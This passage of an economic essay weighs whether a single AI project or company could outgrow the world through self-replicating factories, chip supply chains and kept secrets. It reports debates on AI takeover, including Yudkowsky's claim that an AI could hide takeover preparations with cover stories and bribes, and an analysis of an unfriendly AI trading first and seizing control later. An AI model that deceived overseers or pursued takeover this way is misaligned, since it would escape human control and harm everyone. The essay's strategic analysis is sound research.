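Once growth reaches this ceiling, it is linear instead of exponential. Suppose the project starts with $1 billion of equipment that could double every year. After six or seven years of exponential growth, it owns about $100 billion of equipment and needs the whole $1 billion of outside parts to double again. From then on it adds $100 billion a year, which is only 10% growth by the time it owns $1 trillion. If a tenth of its equipment also wears out each year, and the replacements need the same outside parts,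 its total never passes $1 trillion, because by then all the parts go into replacements.

Raising *c* from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the ceiling ten times higher, and raising it to 0.999 makes it ten times higher again. Learning to make the last few missing parts therefore raises the ceiling more than learning to make all the earlier ones did.

A project that sells its products could buy more parts each year, but only as fast as its suppliers expand. If they expand by 20% a year, the project's equipment will eventually grow by 20% a year too, even if its machines could copy themselves in a month. The project could also stockpile parts before it stops trading. With *c* at 0.99, meaning that it can make 99% of its equipment by value, $10 billion of parts would be enough for $1 trillion of equipment. Or it could learn to make the parts it had been buying, though the machines for that may need other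 parts it can't make.

Robot makers already face a limit of this kind. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* concludes that most components don't hold back production. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a motor move a joint slowly and accurately. The current supply of reducers would limit production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, and output has doubled every six months since 2022. At that pace they would reach the limit in about two and a half years. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit as demand grows, but they would do so for paying customers, not for a project that doesn't trade.

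### A factory that copies itself

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought engineers and academics together at the University of Santa Clara to study automation in space. One team designed a factory that could build copies of itself on the Moon. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*.

A rocket would land a "seed" of about 100 tons on the Moon. Robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would separate it into metals and other materials, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. The seed would make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one complete copy.

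Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated that after 18 years of growth the factory could produce more than 4 billion tons a year, roughly the output of all human industry at the time. This assumes that all the machines work together on each new copy, and that each copy joins in as soon as it is ready. If each unit instead spends a year building its own copy, and the first year goes into setting up, output doubles 17 times and reaches only about 13 million tons a year.

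Both figures also assume full closure. Freitas and Gilbreath cite closure estimates of 90 to 96%, but these come from earlier studies of space factories that made other products, not copies of themselves. The missing 4 to 10%, which engineers called "vitamin parts", included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The NASA team measured a factory's necessary imports by weight. If 5% of the weight came from Earth, 4 billion tons of new machinery would need 200 million tons of imported parts. If rockets delivered 100 tons a year, the factory could add only 2,000 tons of machinery a year. Measuring by weight makes a factory look more self-sufficient than measuring by value, because a kilogram of chips costs far more than a kilogram of steel.

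The team also calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to get the elements it needed. A factory that used only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery, while one that used the 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry would need nearly 3,000. Yet in every case, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery supplied more than 90% of the material. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10% might be cheaper, and that a factory meant to be fully self-sufficient should avoid rare elements.

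Supplying the parts is harder to plan than supplying the elements. The engineers would list every part in the factory, add a machine for each part the factory couldn't make, add that machine's parts to the list, and repeat. If each part on the list requires an average of *m* new parts, the list grows to 1/(1 − *m*) times its original length when *m* is below 1, and never ends when *m* is 1 or more. A factory that starts with 10,000 kinds of part ends up with 20,000 if *m* is 0.5 and a million if *m* is 0.99.

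The team argued that the list of machines needed must end somewhere because the world's machines already make all the world's machines. This shows only that a complete set exists, and the example is the entire world economy. Freitas and Gilbreath say the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown. They also found that in a 100-ton factory, some equipment, such as the chemical plants, was already close to its smallest practical size. Freitas and Zachary describe the numbers as crude estimates meant to prove a principle, and nobody has built such a factory since.

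Automation alone doesn't produce closure. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open in 1980, where robots would make other robots. The company expected the plant to produce $70 million of equipment in its first year with only 100 staff. But a factory that needs hardly any workers may still need steel, motors and chips from other firms.

### Yudkowsky's race between nanofactories

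A living cell makes most of its own parts, so a system doesn't always need a whole economy to do this. Yudkowsky's post "Total Nano Domination" (27 November 2008) considers machines with that ability. A tiny factory that could build things atom by atom could use the atoms around it as perfect spare parts, and if it could also make solar cells, it would have its own energy supply.

He thought this would change what a small group could do alone. Engelbart had to buy chips from companies like Intel and power from an electricity company. However clever his team became, it couldn't improve those chips or make the power cheaper. A group that made its own chips and power could use each improvement to make further improvements, without waiting for suppliers.

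Yudkowsky also argued that races become less stable once the competitors have absorbed their supply chains. Today, when a laboratory reports a battery that is 50% better, it may take years to reach a factory, if it ever does. If a country could rebuild all its weapons with the new battery within minutes, its rivals would treat the same report as an emergency. He thought a self-copying factory sent back to 1950 with a library of designs might let someone take over the world, whereas a modern computer wouldn't, because the computing industry depends on chip factories.

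Yudkowsky then gave reasons to expect a gradual transition. Self-replication isn't all or nothing, since a machine might make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive chip. If 25 countries were racing, none would suddenly find that it alone had self-replication. The leading country would also need to design and debug weapons, which might take longer than its lead lasted. He thought a smooth path was possible and said he didn't really believe in the detailed scenario.

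The ceiling on growth weakens his first reason. Going from 99% to 100% closure is a small technical advance, but it removes the limit on a country's growth, while a rival at 99% can still add only $100 for each dollar of outside parts. Gradual progress toward self-replication could therefore end in a sudden economic advantage. The rival would avoid this disadvantage if it could buy as many of the missing parts as it wanted.

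Hanson had discussed that advantage in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, an essay he cited during the debate. He takes assumptions that people often make together and adds them one at a time. First, manufacturers can place atoms precisely. Next, general-purpose factories displace specialized ones, then small factories in or near homes displace large ones, and then those factories become so cheap that they are usually idle, as home computers are. A factory can copy itself in much less than a year only in the last scenario.

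Each step in the argument that one project could build its own machines needs its own justification. For example, a specialized factory uses less time, energy and material to make its product than a general-purpose factory would, so the general-purpose factory is better only if its savings on design and retooling are larger.

Hanson conceded that self-reproducing machines could give the first company or military to build them a "large and sudden" cost advantage. The size of the advantage depends on how expensive production was just before, and how suddenly it arrives depends on the copying time and the leader's head start. The leader also needs product designs that exploit the cheaper production. So Hanson accepted that one project could pull far ahead through manufacturing in principle, but only in the scenario he thought least likely.

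"Whither Manufacturing?", posted on 2 December 2008, argued that people had drawn too broad a lesson from the personal computer's success. In the 1970s, many experts expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because calculations were cheaper on large machines. They overlooked how much trouble sharing would cause, and personal computers won. But the post argued that production doesn't always become more local, and that even computing was becoming less local again.

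A tank's capacity grows with its volume, while its cost grows roughly with its surface area. A plant with eight times the throughput costs only about four times as much to build and run, so each unit costs about half as much. Large plants near their raw materials can stay cheaper even if no people work in them. Local plants save on transport and can offer more variety, so the best size varies from product to product. Hanson added that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve their quality, which makes their work hard to automate without advanced AI.

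In the comments, Hanson pointed out that if production isn't local, an AI will find it harder to build the equipment for a takeover unnoticed. Yudkowsky replied that a clever enough AI could invent cover stories or pay bribes, and that the protein orders he had already described would raise no alarm. He added that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are fairly general factories that can copy themselves. Hanson answered that this assumed extreme intelligence, since a week-old program with no other visible effect on the world would have to know how to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than everyone else's.

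Biology proves that small self-copying factories can exist, but not that anyone could design one that makes chips or power stations without years of experiments. Nobody has yet designed one.

### Advanced chips

A self-sufficient AI project would need to make its own advanced chips, which no single country can do today. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on these chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Each machine has about 100,000 parts. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply the mirrors and the laser, and an ASML subsidiary in California makes the light source.

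TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the world's most advanced processors, including Nvidia's. It also relies on American and Japanese companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for machines that deposit and etch thin layers of material. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Engineers design the chips with software from a few firms, most of them American.

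In his Forethought essay, Davidson asks readers to imagine that the United States had to rediscover everything ASML has learned before making more chips.

China is the best available test of how quickly a determined country can replace such suppliers. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine there, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and the tools to make them. In 2024, the Chinese government set up its third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

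In 2023, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre-class chips for Huawei's phones without EUV machines. It used older ASML machines and printed the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. In December 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights examined a newer Huawei phone chip and found that SMIC had improved its process but still could not match the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung had been using since 2020.

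Huawei's AI chips depended on foreign parts too. Bloomberg reported that TechInsights took apart samples of the Ascend 910C, one of Huawei's leading AI chips in 2025, and found processor pieces from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei could keep using these vitamin parts only while its stocks lasted, or if somebody found a way around the controls.

China has also made progress on chipmaking machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters also reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, but were relaxing the rule for advanced lines because Chinese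 suppliers could not yet provide all the equipment those lines needed.

If half of a new line's equipment is Chinese, each dollar of foreign machines supports two dollars of new capacity, compared with ten dollars if 90% were Chinese. Losing its foreign suppliers would therefore still slow China's expansion sharply, although it could keep using the machines it has.

A small project would find it much harder than China to build its own chipmaking machines. China produces about a sixth of world output, has millions of engineers, and has made chips a national priority for years. According to Reuters, it also had outside help with its prototype, including former ASML engineers and parts from second-hand machines. A project that had cut itself off from the world would not have that help.

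But export controls on a country of human engineers don't show what a large workforce of capable AI engineers could do. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If a quarter of that time went into building parts and waiting for tests, even an AI that thought infinitely fast would need four and a half years. The quarter is only an illustration, and AI might find a simpler method that ASML missed. Still, a project that had to repeat even a few years of ASML's work would lose any lead of only months.

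### A trillion dollars of machines, doubling monthly

In Davidson's appendix on a single company, the company first gains a monopoly on the best AI. If it automates AI research before its rivals, it might gain a temporary lead, then strengthen it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or even sabotaging competitors. For a while, it would control nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality.

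To produce more than half of world output, it would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, the factories, machines and other equipment that production depends on. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion. Even at $1 trillion a year the company couldn't buy enough, so its machines would have to build more machines before a rival caught up in AI. He makes what he calls a generous assumption, that the company acquires $1 trillion of equipment and still has nine months left. If the equipment then doubled every month, the company would own

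$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

which is more than everyone else combined. The table shows how much the result depends on the doubling time. The last column gives the value of outside parts that the company would need during those nine months if its closure were 0.99.

| Doubling time | Equipment after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion | Outside parts needed in nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
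| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months | $5.1 trillion |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months | $220 billion |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years | $18 billion |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years | $7 billion |

Davidson's calculation leaves out parts the company can't make itself, so it assumes either that there are none or that suppliers can expand as fast as the company. If the company doubled every month and had to buy 1% of its parts by value, it would need to buy $5.1 trillion of them in nine months. That is more than six times what the world spent on chips in 2025, which was a little under $800 billion according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Half of the purchases would fall in the last month, and by then the company's suppliers and their governments would have noticed. Davidson expects governments to have strong reasons to intervene, since factories on that scale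 could also make weapons.

He doubts that physical capital would double every month soon after human-level AI, because he estimates that doubling would take about a year. At that speed the company would need almost nine years to outgrow the world, even if the rest of the world didn't grow at all. In a note he later added to the essay, he says he should have considered the AI that exists just after a software intelligence explosion, not AI that only matches people. He expects the stock of machines to double faster with this better AI, and now thinks it more plausible that a company could outgrow the world.

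The revision makes his argument depend on the software feedback loop. If the loop dies out, as it did in about half of Tadepalli's simulations, the company has only human-level AI, and the estimate of about a year still applies. If the loop accelerates, the company may have better engineers than any in history, but they will still have to build and test physical things.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how such growth might unfold across a whole economy in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They expect this growth to start after the intelligence explosion and to be slower. At first, AI would direct human workers. They guess that this could make individual workers about twice as productive and firms run about three times as well, and that about twice as many people could do manual work. Together, these changes would give a twelvefold gain within a few years,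 which they round to about tenfold.

Robots then take over the manual work. With today's physical technology and AI that does all the thinking, *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. The last stage is nanotechnology. Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill also discuss weekly doublings, and how far natural resources would limit them, in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* If the company's $1 trillion of equipment doubled every week, it would pass $400 trillion in about nine weeks.

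The argument that robots will follow soon after human-level AI is fairly strong on the software side. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* points out that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot from a distance. But someone has to build the robot, and production of robots of all kinds currently doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI. Cutting the doubling time to one year would be a large change, and cutting it to a month would mean growing 36 times as fast.

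The first stage is the hardest for a project that wants to avoid trade, because the tenfold gain comes from millions of people in existing factories, most of which belong to other companies and are in other countries. A company could get the benefit only by hiring those workers, buying the factories or selling advice to their owners. In the robot stage, even if industry as a whole doubled every year, one company might not be able to do so by itself, since it would need to own every step of production or find suppliers that were doubling too.

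A project that did reach full closure might not have to compete for resources on Earth. Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the planet, so whoever first built self-copying factories in space could claim far more energy than any country has now. If everyone claimed resources in proportion to their output, expanding into space would not change anyone's share, though it could make an existing lead permanent. The leader's share would rise only if being first let it claim more than a proportional amount, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

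## Whether a leader can sell to the world and still keep its methods

Hanson's answer to Bostrom left a small project with a dilemma. It can protect its gains by isolating itself, but then it loses the income that would pay for chips and power. If it trades to earn that income, customers and rivals can learn from what it sells.

Many companies read what others publish and sell products that use their own inventions, but hide how they make them. Coca-Cola has sold its drink around the world for more than a century without publishing the recipe, though other firms sell drinks that taste much the same.

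Yudkowsky agreed that nations lose their leads partly because knowledge crosses borders. In a 2013 report included in his book with Hanson, he gave this as the reason the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead. That reason wouldn't apply to a project that took in everyone's ideas and let none of its own out.

### How large a lead secrets can build

Suppose a project produces a share *s* of its field's new ideas and keeps each one secret for *D* years, while everyone else publishes at once. At any moment it knows *D* years' worth of its own ideas that nobody else has. Measured in years of the whole field's progress, its lead is

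*s* × *D*.

A lab that produces 5% of the field's ideas and keeps each one secret for a year is 18 days ahead, and a lab that produces half of them is six months ahead. The lead then stops growing, because old secrets leak as fast as the lab finds new ones. It would grow without limit only if secrets never leaked. Even a lab that produced all of the field's new ideas would be ahead by no more than the time it kept each one secret.

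Hanson's dilemma also appears in the formula. Selling brings in money for research, which raises the lab's share, *s*, but it lets buyers study the product, which shortens the time its secrets last, *D*. If selling doubles the lab's share to 10% and cuts the life of its secrets from twelve months to eight, its lead rises from 18 days to 24, so it should sell. If its secrets would last only five months, the lead would fall from 18 days to 15.

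In "Emulations Go Foom" (22 November 2008), Hanson imagined a race to build the first emulated human brains. He expected some project to start selling them as soon as they cost much less than the wages of a profession whose members it could scan. Selling might cause more leaks, he wrote, but the revenue would probably be "irresistible". The revenue might also help the seller pull ahead, although buyers and regulators could take months or years to accept the product. Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

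Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, doubted that profit would decide whether a leader sold its AI. If a chief executive expects the product to overturn the economy in which he would spend the profits, he has little reason to release it for money. Shulman also thought that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would nationalize the firm.

He said that organizations often keep technical secrets for months, and that armies have kept some for much longer when their members supported the cause. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Germany better than from the Soviet Union, partly because some of its scientists sympathized with communism. A project staffed by copies of a few loyal people might therefore keep secrets unusually well. Hanson replied that even twins fight, and that firms would select people to scan based on their sanity and earning power, not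 extreme loyalty.

### "Total Tech Wars"

Hanson's post of 29 November 2008, "Total Tech Wars", discussed a different reason to hide technology. He argued that people can describe any new technology as a total war, in which their side must get it first and share nothing. If a large enough group believes this, others have to behave as if it were true, so a total war is "a self-fulfilling prophecy". He accepted that if the first team to emulate a brain thought it was in such a war, it might turn its sudden lead into military power instead of trading. But he saw nothing in the technology that required this, and asked people not to encourage total-war thinking.

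In the comments, Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on how progress in the technology works, and described three possibilities.

- **Smooth progress.** Nobody takes everything, even if the participants share nothing.
- **Steep progress.** If nobody shares, one participant's gains compound until it dominates the rest. If everyone shares, the leader controls only a small part of the progress and can't dominate.
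- **Cliffs, or progress that is hard to share.** Even if the participants have traded every advance so far, the next discovery may give one of them the option of taking over. A participant might also leave the arrangement, keep its own advances private while watching what others publish, and win that way.

He thought a self-fulfilling war was possible only when progress is steep. He placed nanotechnology there and AI among the cliffs.

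When progress is steep, each participant does best by copying what it expects the others to do. Sharing when the others share gives it their advances and keeps anyone from dominating, but sharing when they hoard gives away its work for nothing. Even if all the participants want to share, they can't easily check that the others are sharing everything. Yudkowsky had made this point two days earlier about emulated researchers, writing that a state would have to trust every partner not to be hiding a trick for running them ten times faster.

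Hanson suggested that rivals buy shares in one another, so that each gains when another wins. He took the idea from *Imperial*, a board game in which players are bankers who lend to warring nations. A player whose nation is under threat can buy control of the attacker instead of fighting. Rival AI labs could buy shares in one another without revealing their methods, but competition regulators might object.

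Yudkowsky also concluded that an "unfriendly" AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, would take over the universe rather than trade once it had a decisive lead. In his comparison, trading was worth 10 to the AI and taking over was worth 1,000.

The size of these numbers matters less than the assumption that a decisive lead makes success certain. If taking over is worth 1,000 to the AI, trading is worth 10 and a failed takeover is worth nothing, taking over is the better choice when its chance of success is above 1%. If failure instead leaves the AI with a loss of 1,000, because people shut it down and destroy what it values, the chance must be above 50.5%. An AI that is unsure of winning may therefore prefer to trade. It may also trade first and take over later, since sales would add to its strength, so peaceful trade today is weak evidence about what a leader will do after its lead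 has grown.

Hanson replied that a contest with everything at stake is a total war whether the winner shoots the losers or starves them. He noted that any technology can look winner-take-all if people expect others to treat it that way. Hanson said he had not yet seen the very good extra argument Yudkowsky would need to show that AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology. He added that governments tend to overestimate the advantage of being first and have wasted a great deal of money on races they believed they had to win.

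Hanson is right that listing the three possibilities doesn't settle which one describes AI. Language model development since then looks most like steep progress, because labs have improved quickly and rivals have kept up by copying. But frequent copying so far doesn't rule out a cliff ahead.

### How long secrets have lasted

In a study published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how quickly their rivals learned about their work. Rivals usually knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and usually had detailed information about how it worked within about a year of its development. Processes leaked somewhat more slowly than products, because a firm can use a process in private. Rivals learned from staff who changed jobs, from suppliers and customers, at professional meetings, from patents, and by taking products apart.

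A company that knows how a rival's product works still needs time and money to copy it. In 1981, Mansfield and two colleagues reported that, across 48 new products, imitation took about 70% as long as the original development and cost about 65% as much. Patents gave limited protection, since competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. In a survey of American manufacturers published in 2000, managers said that secrecy had protected about half of their new processes, while patents had protected less than a quarter.

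Some firms shared their methods with competitors. The economic historian Robert Allen described how ironmakers in the Cleveland district of England told one another how tall their furnaces were and how hot they ran the air blast. They learned from each other's experiments, and over about 20 years the whole district built taller furnaces that used less fuel. Engineers at competing American steel plants in the 1980s also answered one another's technical questions, partly because they expected a favour in return. A firm that refused to help would soon have stopped getting answers, so it was hard for firms like these to keep learning from rivals without sharing their own methods.

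Secrecy also harms the project itself, because outside experts can't point out its mistakes or suggest better methods. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that the more powerful side is more likely to win disputes within secret projects, because neither side can appeal to independent scientists. A lab that hid all its methods might therefore keep a bad idea for longer than an open lab would.

AI methods have leaked faster than the products in Mansfield's survey. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap varies by task and is 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's estimate compares only released models, so it leaves out any lead that a lab keeps private.

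OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, o1, shows how little a company has to reveal for rivals to copy its methods. OpenAI hid the steps the model wrote while working on a problem, citing competitive advantage as one reason. But it published a chart showing that the model's scores rose as it spent more computing on each answer. Davidson thinks this chart alone made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Rivals who know that a method works can stop spending time on the alternatives, and a company that sells the result can hardly hide that it works.

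A rival can also learn from a model's answers through *distillation*, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere did this with only 1,000 questions and the reasoning that one of Google's models wrote in answering them. They trained an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba for 26 minutes on 16 chips, and it then beat the first version of o1 OpenAI released on competition mathematics. Alibaba's model must already have had most of this ability, so the low cost of the extra training doesn't mean that anyone can copy a frontier model for a few dollars.

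A distilled model can also be a worse copy than it appears. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated its confident style well enough to impress human judges. But the models' factual accuracy hardly improved, and they did better only on the kinds of task in their training data.

Labs treat copying through a model's outputs as a serious threat. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check the accusation, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. If it is accurate, copying can start within a day of a model going on sale.

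### What the labs sell and what they keep

The leading labs already sell access to their models while keeping their methods secret. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and computing use out of its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. Customers send questions to a model on the lab's own computers and get answers back, but they never receive the weights. A rival that buys access therefore gets only the model's answers, whereas a rival carmaker can buy a car and take it apart.

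Labs also keep some of their most capable systems from most customers. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in September 2026, according to AFP, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. In October, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes announcement. Mathematicians can use the proofs, but rival labs can't query the model or train on its answers.

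OpenAI limited Astra mainly because it feared misuse, not because it wanted to outgrow anyone. But a lab that holds a model back for safety can still use it for its own research, just as it could if it were trying to outgrow others.

Hiding their methods hasn't stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from earning money. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. These figures weaken Hanson's dilemma, since both companies sell worldwide without publishing how they train their models. But the two compete closely, so the figures don't show that either could keep a growing lead.

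Competition limits how long a lab can keep its models to itself. If its best model is *L* months ahead of its rivals' products and it keeps each new model private for *h* months, it sells models only *L* − *h* months ahead. With the four-month lead over open-weight models, a lab that waited two months would sell models two months ahead. If it waited four months, customers could get an equally good open-weight model and pay only for the computers to run it. A lab therefore has to divide its lead between its own research and its customers. It can do both comfortably only with a long lead, which the middle course was supposed to produce.

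### Whether copying would speed up too

Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 post that one project could still dominate in a slow takeoff, by which he meant something like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought the strongest country had several times been able to defeat the whole world as it was 30 years earlier, and asked readers to picture the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910. If progress went 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years, which AI projects sometimes have, would give the same advantage as those 30 years.

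In the comments, a critic said that Kokotajlo's model left out trade. The critic argued that most projects pay to use other people's private inventions, so a project that hoards its own can compete only if it keeps buying from others. If it doesn't sell, it has less money for computing and falls behind. Kokotajlo replied that this is true in the long run, but that projects can live for years on money from investors or a rich parent company. He added, however, that in a fast-growing economy those backers might soon be relatively poor. If the economy doubled every year and an investor's fortune stayed the same, his share of the world's wealth would fall to an eighth of what it was in three years.

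They also disagreed about who could spy on whom. Kokotajlo thought the leader would have the advantage, because one company can keep secrets much more easily than the rest of the economy can. Among thousands of rival firms, someone will always sell or leak ideas, so keeping them from the leader would take something close to a worldwide embargo.

In a later review, Kokotajlo wrote that one of the post's key arguments had an important flaw, and he recommended leaving the post out of a collection of the year's best posts. In 2025, he still relied on its section about leaks and spies when he replied to Davidson's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world.

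Davidson named the spread of technology as the objection he was least sure how to answer. AI supplies thinking, which is worth most when it directs workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are outside the leading country. He imagined American AI telling workers in Germany how to make better robots in German factories. The robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. Germany would tax them, and its engineers could take them apart to see how they work.

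He added that American companies would compete to make these sales even if the sales reduced America's share of the world economy. A company that refused would lose the contract to a competitor, and the technology would spread anyway. To prevent this, the government would have to block deals that made both sides richer, which many Americans would dislike.

Kokotajlo's main reply was that people leak, spy and copy at a human pace. If one country's progress ran 100 times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. They might not understand some of the products at all. Davidson answered that if AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, because copiers already have clues to work from.

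It turned out that Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leader had superhuman AI, while Davidson was assuming that its rivals had something similar, either their own or rented from the leader. The table shows how much this difference matters if copying an invention takes a year at today's pace, the leader's own progress is 100 times faster than today's, and AI speeds up all of the copier's work except any share that waits for people.

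| The copier's AI | Share that waits for people | Time to copy | Leader's advantage, in years of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 months | 100 |
| 10 times faster | None | 5 weeks | 10 |
| 10 times faster | A tenth | 10 weeks | 19 |
| 100 times faster | None | 4 days | 1 |
| 100 times faster | A tenth | 6 weeks | 11 |

Kokotajlo is right about the first row and Davidson about the fourth. The last row favours Kokotajlo, but it assumes that waiting for people slows others and not the leader. If a tenth of the leader's work also had to wait for people, the leader could never work more than ten times as fast as today.

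The outcome then depends on how good the rivals' AI is. Kokotajlo expected an AI six months behind to be very uncompetitive during an intelligence explosion. Davidson partly agreed, estimating that in a scenario like AI 2027 a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times more researchers who were also much smarter and thought four times faster. But he thought the software explosion would run out and rivals would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. They could still catch up if building the new factories took many more years. Kokotajlo expected the factory building to overlap with the software explosion, so that the leader would already own more than half of the useful machines.

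Renting the leader's AI might also help rivals copy the leader's products. If several American companies sold access to their AI, German firms could use it to copy American products, because a seller of AI loses little when someone copies another company's robot. A company that both made the AI and used it to design robots would have good reason to forbid this.

### A company that trades its way to dominance

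A single company can control the spread of its technology better than a country can, because the company makes all the sales itself and bears the loss when a buyer learns too much. Davidson therefore thinks this spread would be less of a problem for a company than for a country.

Kokotajlo described how such a company might trade until it no longer needed to. It would sell profitable products such as drugs, films, software and advice, and spend the money on raw materials and labour. With those it would build machines for a robot economy that could expand by itself, and it would keep these machines rather than sell them. Once it had enough of them, it would outgrow everyone else, and the money it had earned would hardly matter. It would also keep its best AI for itself and sell the second best, which would still be far better than anything its rivals could offer.

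This plan answers Hanson's dilemma better than UberTool's did, because the company has revenue throughout and hides only what matters most. But it needs a much longer lead than today's, because the company's second-best model has to be far ahead of its rivals' best. It also needs suppliers to keep selling to a company that is about to make them irrelevant.

Davidson used ASML to show why suppliers might not cooperate cheaply. If a lab with superhuman AI wanted better chipmaking machines, it would make faster progress with ASML's help, so ASML could ask for a large share of the profits. If the lab refused, ASML could wait six months and work with the second-place lab. If enough suppliers could bargain this way, they would take much of the value, and the lab's share of the world economy would grow too slowly for it to outgrow the rest.

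Kokotajlo thought the lab could get around ASML by stealing its data, buying the company, bribing its staff or paying its suppliers to work for the lab instead. He added that few other suppliers have as strong a monopoly. Davidson doubted that theft would work, because such firms already keep valuable data on offline machines and in their employees' heads. He thought replacing ASML through its suppliers would still take many months, because ASML built up its factories with years of those suppliers' output.

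Several of these methods are crimes, and all of them would attract attention. They also move the argument away from growth, since a company that wins by theft and bribery has not outgrown anyone by trading. Davidson considered sabotage the strongest argument for Kokotajlo's view. If the leader could stop everyone else from building comparable AI for years, ASML would have no second-placed lab to wait for. Kokotajlo thought a company might do the same by persuading its government to merge all the labs' computers into one project led by the company.

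He also expected secrets to be easier to keep once AIs did the research. No people would know anything important any more, a foreign government could not plant a human spy among AIs, and the company could stop its AIs from leaking much more easily than it could stop thousands of employees. Davidson accepted that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they accounted for only a small part of how technology spreads. He thought OpenAI's publicity and sales probably did more than spies to help others build reasoning models.

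Replacing the staff with AI would close the channel that worried Shulman and end the job changes that Mansfield's firms described. Customers could still study the company's products, and rivals could still train on its AI's answers. The change would also create a new danger, because a thief who copied the AI's weights would get every researcher the company had, rather than what one hired-away engineer remembered, and would need only enough chips to run them.

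Davidson said that, on economic grounds, he would still bet against one company outgrowing the world, though he found it more plausible after the exchange. They agreed that much would depend on how long the leader was the only one with superhuman AI. That period could be shorter than the time it takes to build a factory. The company would then still be buying most of its machines from others, even if it had hidden its methods perfectly.
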